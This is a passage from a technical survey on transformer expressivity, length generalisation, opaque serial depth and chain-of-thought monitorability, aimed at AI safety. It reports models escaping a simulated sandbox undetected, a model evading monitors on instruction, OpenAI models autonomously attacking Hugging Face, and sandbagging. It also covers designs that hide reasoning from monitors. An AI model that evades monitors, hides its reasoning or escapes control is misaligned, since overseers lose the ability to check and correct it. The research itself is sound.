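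Much ordinary text doesn't require this kind of tracking. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can reread its whole input, so it can often look up the current state instead of tracking it. For example, the last sentence in which a character moved may be enough to tell where that character is now. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) adds that the permutation task lacks some properties of state tracking in conversation and code. But harder updates do occur in real programs. Petty and colleagues examined a set of Python functions and counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many had very few such steps, but many others had a great many, as happens in programs that repeatedly swap or increment variables.

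### Agents and their monitors

The TC0 bound constrains an agent very little, because the agent can write intermediate results, read them back and run programs. It still applies to whatever the agent works out without writing anything down, which is why some researchers treat depth as a safety measure.

The bound applies more directly to a monitor that judges an agent's output in a single pass. He, Fan and colleagues show that such a monitor can check a long chain of reasoning if each step follows easily from a few earlier ones. It can check all the steps in parallel, then confirm that all of them passed. If the agent leaves out the steps and writes only the final arrangement after 1,000 swaps, the monitor has to redo the computation in one pass. Real monitors have finite inputs, so the theorem does not prove that they will fail. But an agent that reasons in text can do more computation than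 a single-pass monitor, and developers can reduce that advantage by letting the monitor reason in text too.

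## Which learned procedures extend to longer inputs

A monitor trained on short transcripts may have to judge much longer ones. Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any in the training data. Even if a transformer can express a procedure that works at every length, training may find weights that work only at the lengths it covered.

Length generalisation is possible because, apart from the encoding of positions, a transformer's weights define a function on texts of every length, so a network that learns the right procedure from short texts will also apply it to long ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 numbers, and the models were almost perfect on sequences of 150. By contrast, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length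 Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite an experiment in which models with up to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones.

To explain such differences, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used RASP-L, a programming language without loops in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if no shorter program fits the training data but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture agreed with their experiments. They also used it to reformat addition and other hard problems so that models generalised to longer inputs. But nobody had defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task.

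### A language for counting

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is precise enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program computes values at each position of a text from the tokens up to that position. It can check which token is at the position, combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not", count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. The program has the same number of lines for texts of every length.

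This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a
B(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b
M(i) = true if A(i) > B(i)

The answer is the value of M at the last position. For the string "baaba", it is "yes":

| Position | Token | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | a | 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | a | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | b | 2 | 2 | no |
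| 5 | a | 3 | 2 | yes |

A transformer can easily imitate this program. For a string of any length, attention that spreads its weight evenly gives the shares of a's and b's so far, and the feed-forward layer compares them.

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of a's in a string is even. A C-RASP program can count the a's, but it can only compare that count with other counts. Checking whether the count equals 0, 2, 4 and so on takes more lines as strings get longer. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no C-RASP program computes parity at every length. TC0 circuits can compute parity, so the circuit bound does not separate it from majority.

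They prove the same for a task that resembles a light switch. The token a turns the switch off, b turns it on, and e leaves it alone. To determine the final setting, a model must find the most recent a or b, however far back it is. Counting tokens isn't enough, because counts don't include their order. Liu and colleagues had already found that transformers make errors on a task of this kind, which they called flip-flop, although recurrent networks handle it easily. An agent has a similar problem when it must work out whether a permission still holds after a user has granted and withdrawn it many times.

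### A theorem about an ideal learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. For each window size n, the learner sees the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 tokens. It considers only transformers that process a text the same way wherever it starts in the window. It then picks one close to the simplest among those that make no mistakes on the inputs it has seen. Complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and how strongly position alone directs attention to distant tokens.

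According to the theorem, once the window size n exceeds some N₀, the chosen transformer is always correct on inputs of up to n tokens, twice the length it has seen. This holds because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many different procedures. Each wrong procedure makes a mistake on some input of finite length, and the learner discards it once it sees inputs of that length. If a task has no procedure of this kind that works at every length, the learner must keep choosing more complex transformers as the inputs get longer.

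Many functions fit the same short inputs, so training loss alone can't determine which one a model learns. The theorem adds a preference that selects one of them, but real training may not share that preference. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so the existence of a short program doesn't mean that the network will learn it easily. Real training also uses only a sample of the possible inputs, while the learner in the theorem sees all of them, including more than 10¹⁵ strings for inputs of 50 a's and b's.

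### Predictions and outcomes

The theory has nevertheless predicted experiments well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none. They also learned to copy longer strings when every token was different, which a C-RASP program can do, but not when tokens repeated, which no C-RASP program can do.

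*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program. Among its examples, the language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language built from ab and aabb, which looks almost the same, does not.

A running total that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b shows why. In the language with bbaa, the total goes below zero only during that block, and each time it must reach −2 exactly once. A program can check this by comparing the number of drops below zero with the number of visits to −2. In the language with aabb, the total rises to 2 in some blocks and only to 1 in others. After aab, the total is 1 and the next token must be b, because the block has already reached 2. After a single a, the total is also 1, but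 the next token can be either letter. To distinguish these cases over any distance, a model has to track what happened most recently, as in the flip-flop task.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a program and soon collapsed on the others. The pattern did not change when they used ten times as much training data for 100 of the languages. It also held for 50 languages that were more complicated, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

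For each language, the researchers chose the network size that did best on the longest tests, and they tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The successes therefore show that training can find a procedure that extends to longer inputs, but not that a typical run will find one. The failures are more convincing, because even this favourable selection did not produce a success.

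Whether a procedure extends to longer inputs also depends on how the model encodes positions. For example, a C-RASP program can tell whether a string of a's has an even length if it has a positional encoding that repeats every two positions, but not if it has no encoding. The guarantee covers models with no positional encoding or with a separate learned vector for each position. Many current models instead use rotary encodings, which build relative distance into attention, and the evidence that these models succeed where a program exists is experimental.

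### How much training is enough

The theorem establishes that some N₀ exists but not how large it is. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even for programs that nest one count inside another only once. To identify the right program, a learner must see, for each other candidate, an input on which the two differ. C-RASP programs can check whether the counts of different letters in an input solve a system of equations such as x · y = z. An algorithm that could decide whether two programs ever differ could therefore decide whether any such system has a solution in whole numbers, which is known to be impossible.

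If attention also uses a fixed number of bits, one can calculate a sufficient training length, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the model. For example, a small program can accept exactly those strings with at least 65,536 a's. On all shorter strings, it gives the same output as a program that rejects everything. Many real tasks need far shorter inputs than these worst cases, but a developer still can't infer from a program's small size that training on moderately long inputs was enough.

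Some tasks that have a program still cause trouble in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied bounded parity, where a string must contain an even number of a's, and at most 2k. A program can compare the count with each even number up to 2k, so the theory predicts success for every k. The paper compared this task with checking whether a string has more than k a's, and tested the same four-layer transformer on both, using strings two to three times as long as those in training.

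Accuracy on the simple threshold was at least 93.8% for every k tested. On bounded parity it was 93.1% for k = 4, 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64. The bounded parity results are worse than they look, because a model that ignored parity and checked only for too many a's would score at least 75%.

Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the difference to program size. The threshold program only has to contain the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits, while the bounded parity program has a line for roughly every even number. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. This upper limit grows polynomially with k for the threshold and exponentially for bounded parity. An upper limit doesn't prove that bounded parity needs more data, and the experiments did not test this by varying the amount of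 data. For k of 16 or more, the models made errors even at the training lengths, so longer inputs don't explain all of the failure.

The refinement matters because every real model has a finite window. Every task on strings of limited length has a C-RASP program, including parity within a window of K tokens, which is bounded parity with a large k. Knowing that a program exists is therefore not enough to predict what a deployed model will do. The prediction has to be based on the program's size, and the theory does not yet convert size into a failure rate.

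### What pretraining changes

All these networks started from random weights, while a deployed model has been trained on trillions of tokens. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on retrieval and copying tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. The model scored perfectly on all six tasks that have a C-RASP program and worse on all four that don't. The failures included finding the token next to the last occurrence of a repeated token, a form of the flip-flop task.

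The theory was less useful for predicting what larger models do from a prompt alone. Veitsman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task. They did badly at finding what followed the first occurrence of a token, although a program exists for that one. They were also better at returning the token after a given one than the token before it, although the two tasks are equally hard according to the theory. These results show that the existence of a program for a task does little to predict whether a pretrained model will perform it when prompted. They don't contradict the theorem, because strings this short are probably well within the lengths seen in pretraining.

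The predicted weakness reappeared when the models copied longer texts, paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin. Errors almost always began at a token that had several different successors in the paragraph. Veitsman and colleagues point out that such errors could matter when a coding assistant copies commit hashes or variable names. They leave open whether length generalisation will matter for models whose training already covers very long contexts.

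### Procedures that use written reasoning

A chain of thought makes a transformer expressive enough to solve problems outside TC0. But Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, prove that if a C-RASP program can generate the whole chain of thought from a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC0. So for harder problems, such as tracking five objects as they change places, the theory does not guarantee that written reasoning will extend to longer inputs. The three models that tracked 1,000 swaps in Lee's tests are not counterexamples, because their training may have included reasoning of that length.

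The difficulty comes from two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something. Kraus and colleagues avoid the copying problem with signpost tokens, which give each place in the input its own label. To find the latest value, they have the model record changes. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the log contains only the entries "0 to 1" and "1 to 0". The variable is now 1 exactly when the log has one more "0 to 1" entry than "1 to 0" entries, so a model can find the latest value by counting. The same method would work for the permission that a user repeatedly grants and withdraws, if the record contained only real changes.

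Kraus and colleagues prove that the ideal learner, given unlimited signposts, can extend any computation a Turing machine can carry out. A real model with a window of N tokens would need at most about N/2 signposts.

Both ideas were tested on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to length 30. For parity, the model alternated between writing "even" and "odd" until it had written one more word than there were ones in the input, and the last word was the answer. Models trained on this format extended it to length 60, while models trained on an ordinary step-by-step format failed. For tracking five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results further.

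The format of the text can also help existing models. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters had to read programs that repeatedly reassigned variables and give the final values without reasoning. They did much better when code comments recorded each variable's old and new value.

Developers could also change the architecture. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) ran the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. This improved length generalisation on parity, addition and copying without the model writing out intermediate steps, but they had to supply the number of passes each example needed during training.

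### Whether other shifts have a "length"

Two properties of length make the theorem possible. Length orders the inputs, so every wrong procedure fails at some definite point in that order, and the correct rule is the same at every length. Longer inputs also need not contain positions that are new to the model. In most of these experiments with learned positional encodings, short training examples started at random places in the window, so the model had been trained on every position before it saw a long input.

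New tools come closest to fitting this pattern. Kraus and colleagues build on C*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP whose programs can check whether two symbols match even if neither was specified in advance. The corresponding theorem covers vocabularies that grow after training. A rule such as "use a tool only if its name is on the user's list" needs only this kind of matching, so it might extend to any number of tools with unfamiliar names. The theorem would not help with a harmful tool that has a harmless name.

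For unfamiliar instructions, the number of clauses or nested exceptions could stand in for input length. One could then test whether, as the flip-flop results suggest, models have more trouble when a later instruction can cancel an earlier one at any distance than when they only have to count or match. But an instruction can also be unfamiliar because it uses a new concept, and nobody has a scale for how new a concept is.

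Extending a learned procedure to higher stakes is harder still. Situations can be ordered by how much money an agent controls, but the right behaviour may change as the amount grows. Suppose an agent should ask for approval before spending more than £10,000, and training never involves more than £1,000. "Never ask" fits the training data as well as the correct rule does and is simpler, so the ideal learner would choose it.

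A preference for simplicity is also weak protection against a model that behaves well below some threshold and badly above it. As the example with 65,536 a's shows, a threshold can take very few extra bits to describe. The theory applies to harmful procedures as much as to useful ones. If a short program describes how a model misleads its monitor on short tasks, we should expect the model to mislead it on long ones too.

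## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

A monitor is more likely to catch a model that misleads it if the model has to write down its reasoning. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, one expert said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways for investigators to piece together what had happened (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

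*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect models to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and forwards through the text. Layer 20's output at one token can directly affect only layers 21 and above at later tokens. It can get back to the first layer only through a sampled token. So a hidden computation can't pass through more layers than the network has, however long the text is.

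To turn this fact about circuits into a claim about safety, we need three premises:

1. The dangerous task takes more dependent steps than a model can do between one written token and the next.
2. Written text is the only way to carry a computation further.
3. The text means what it seems to mean.

If all three hold, a model can't do the task without writing down part of its reasoning in a form that people can follow.

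### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes "more steps than a model can do" precise. It describes the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between one point that people can read, such as a written token, and the next.

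In the TC0 results, gates could take any number of inputs, so depth did not grow with the length of the text. Here a gate takes at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up, which is two levels for four numbers and ten for a thousand.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two levels, one to multiply the input by its weights and one to apply an activation function. The second takes four levels, one to multiply, two to add up four products and one to apply the activation function. The output takes three, so the total depth is 9.

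Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum, which is enough for the safety argument.

### A bound for Gemma 3 1B

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version for practical use at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. They apply it to Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens. Each of those layers takes 73 levels:

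| Part of the layer | Levels |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values (sums of 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
| Match queries with keys (sums of 256 products) | 9 |
| Rescale the scores and apply the exponential function | 2 |
| Average the values over 512 tokens | 11 |
| Combine the attention heads (sums of 1,024 numbers) | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the existing vector | 3 |
| Feed-forward part | 28 |

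Summing 1,152 numbers would normally take 11 levels. It takes 10 here because the model's numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit input.

The other four layers cover the full window of 32,768 tokens, which is 64 times as long and adds six levels, for a total of 79. Choosing the next token takes another 32. The bound is therefore

22 · 73 + 4 · 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had calculated a depth of 4,490 for the same model by hand, and their automatic calculator gave 5,728. Sheffield and colleagues' figure differs because they allow more powerful gates and merge more operations. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method. Each level is a tiny operation, such as one addition, and nobody knows how many levels a step of reasoning takes.

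For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976. Extending the window to about a million tokens would add only 130, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

### Which outputs count as readable

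These figures assume that written tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge this: testing whether people can use an output to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or looking at what training rewarded the output for. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. An output counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

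- Pretraining first taught the model to produce material that people understand there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few markers with a defined meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the tokens, which would adjust them as if they were internal numbers. An agent that meets these conditions has the same depth as a single forward pass, even if it works for weeks, summarises its context in text and exchanges written messages with other agents.

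The choice of rule can matter more than anything else in the calculation. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens to which it assigns high probability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a depth of 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016 (28.6 times as much) if people can't read what passes between rounds, and 23,571 (1.1 times as much) if they can. The higher figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

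To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors at each position to either the eight most probable tokens or those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, coding and science under both limits. Most of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby. This is good evidence for the lower figure. DiffusionGemma still counts as deep under the Redwood rule, however, because pretraining did not give the blended vectors a clear human meaning. Engels and colleagues also warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning, could make a similar model much harder to read.

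Readable intermediate states don't always reveal the reasoning between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model that changes "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" in one round, so a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### The depth of current models

Open-weight models have become deeper only slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, depth grows as the eighth root of compute. At the historical compute growth rate of fivefold a year, depth would rise by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double about every three and a half years.

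Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none deeper than 17,000 levels. This excludes the figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4, which comes from the automatic calculator and would be lower if worked out by hand. One of the deepest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 levels across its 61 layers. This routine has no learned parameters and could hardly contain a plan, so they attribute the model's high figure to a flaw in their definition.

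General rules about which designs are shallow may not hold either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded from one test model that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than others. But the same calculator later gave a depth of 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which has the ordinary design, and a much higher depth for Gemma 4 26B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model.

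OpenAI has made only a short public statement about the depth of its models. In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces the post and guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

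The statement is reassuring, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki did not specify how the company measures depth or whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI could easily increase. GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the usual growth rate of 1.22 times a year, a threefold increase would take five and a half years.

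### What models solve without writing

Researchers can also measure unwritten reasoning directly by asking a model to answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025) did this with easy mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for problems the model solves half the time, as METR does for agents. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times.

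Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

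Rohan Subramani suspected that Astra had seen such problems in training, and so wrote new questions that require several facts in sequence. In one set, each question identifies an airport named after an inventor, and the answer is the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions differ in how they identify the airport.

| The airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
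|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each question 20 or 50 times and confirmed that the models had used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra could manage about four or five steps and Sol two or three. The tests were informal and used only 24 prompts, but they showed Astra's accuracy falling as the chain got longer.

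They also show that the time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor measure of its serial depth. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes even the questions that Astra often gets wrong. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may need fewer dependent steps than one of these questions, if the student spends most of that time trying different approaches that a network can try in parallel.

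Greater depth may explain part of Astra's improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve, without writing anything down, problems that take humans twice as long. Doubling the layers would then multiply that time by about six, which is nearly all of Astra's increase from 6 minutes to 40. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the estimate had several confounders and extra loops probably help less than extra layers.

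Better pretraining is another explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves when a base model predicts text better, and with some changes in architecture. Subramani objects that "more intelligent" doesn't explain how a network fits in more steps, and suggests that loops let the network look up facts stored in its early layers several times. On either explanation, what a model can do without writing increased greatly while depth stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

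### Whether a limit on steps limits harm

Nobody has proved that any dangerous task needs more steps than a current model can do without writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues argue that plans such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model "seem to require a lot of serial cognition", because a planner has to develop a strategy and revise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem which implies that, if widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve every planning problem in Markov decision processes. But that theorem is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and a particular plan could be much easier.

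Parallel computation can replace many sequential steps. Finding the best of 1,024 options one at a time takes 1,023 comparisons in a row, but a network can compare them in pairs, keep the winners, and finish in ten rounds. Permutations can also be combined in pairs, although small trained networks achieved much less with their layers than this method allows. For such reasons, the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts on circuit complexity, argues that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is very low.

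Stored knowledge can also replace reasoning steps. A model that has memorised a plan from its training data doesn't have to work it out, and developers can train a model to do in one forward pass what previously took several steps in its chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't increase depth under their definition.

Some harmful acts also need very little reasoning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes zero to three steps, while taking control away from people would take a great many. The bound is therefore more useful against attempts to take control.

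A UK AISI experiment gives this distinction some support. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Mythos 5.2 was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused.

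### Whether the text stays informative

Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought less readable without changing the depth. Under the Redwood rule, even if training gradually turns a model's reasoning into garbled text, the tokens still count as readable because they started out as natural language. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately accept this drawback to have a figure that developers can calculate in advance. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but worried that developers would then train it to look clean, which could make it less honest.

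OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that any evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Consistent with this, UK AISI found in its tests that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

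Researchers can test whether a model relies on more than the ordinary meaning of its written reasoning by replacing that reasoning with a paraphrase and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Current models often do somewhat worse, but this is weak evidence of hidden meaning, because paraphrasing can also remove useful hedges or produce text unlike anything in training.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gives three causes, none of which requires a deeper network: improved unwritten reasoning, greater control, and the way models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which indirectly puts pressure on the reasoning too.

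### Designs that remove the bound

Changing the architecture can remove the bound. The table below mainly follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the vectors and N the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | What bypasses the written text | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | nothing | L · (log T + log D) |
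| Transformer with k loops per token | nothing between tokens | k · L · (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | a vector passed from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Latent chain of thought | the final vector of each pass | N · L · (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of vectors | the stored vectors | no limit set by L, T or D |

In a latent chain of thought, the model's final vector becomes its next input without first being turned into a token. COCONUT, a 2024 research model from Meta, works this way. If a model like Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its depth would rise from about 2,000 to about two million. A model can also write ordinary text while passing vectors forward unseen, so a visible chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the bound holds.

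Recurrent layers may add less depth than the table suggests. Some of them, such as those in the Mamba family, have a mathematically equivalent parallel form, so Sheffield and colleagues count them as only moderately deeper than attention. A looped transformer can do more hidden computation than it appears to if its early loops can use what later loops stored for previous tokens. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, and depth grows with the length of the text even though the number of loops per token stays fixed.

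Developers have a commercial reason to adopt looped transformers, which can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, according to studies that Kahn mentions. Published models show no clear trend towards more loops. A research model with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops in 2025, while a larger one from July 2026 used two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that other companies will go further even if OpenAI does not.

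Depth alone can't measure how much computation is hidden in a group of models. If many recurrent models exchanged vectors instead of written messages, the group's depth might be no greater than that of one such model running for the same time, but far more computation would be hidden. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the largest amount of computation that one model or a group can do without passing anything through readable text.
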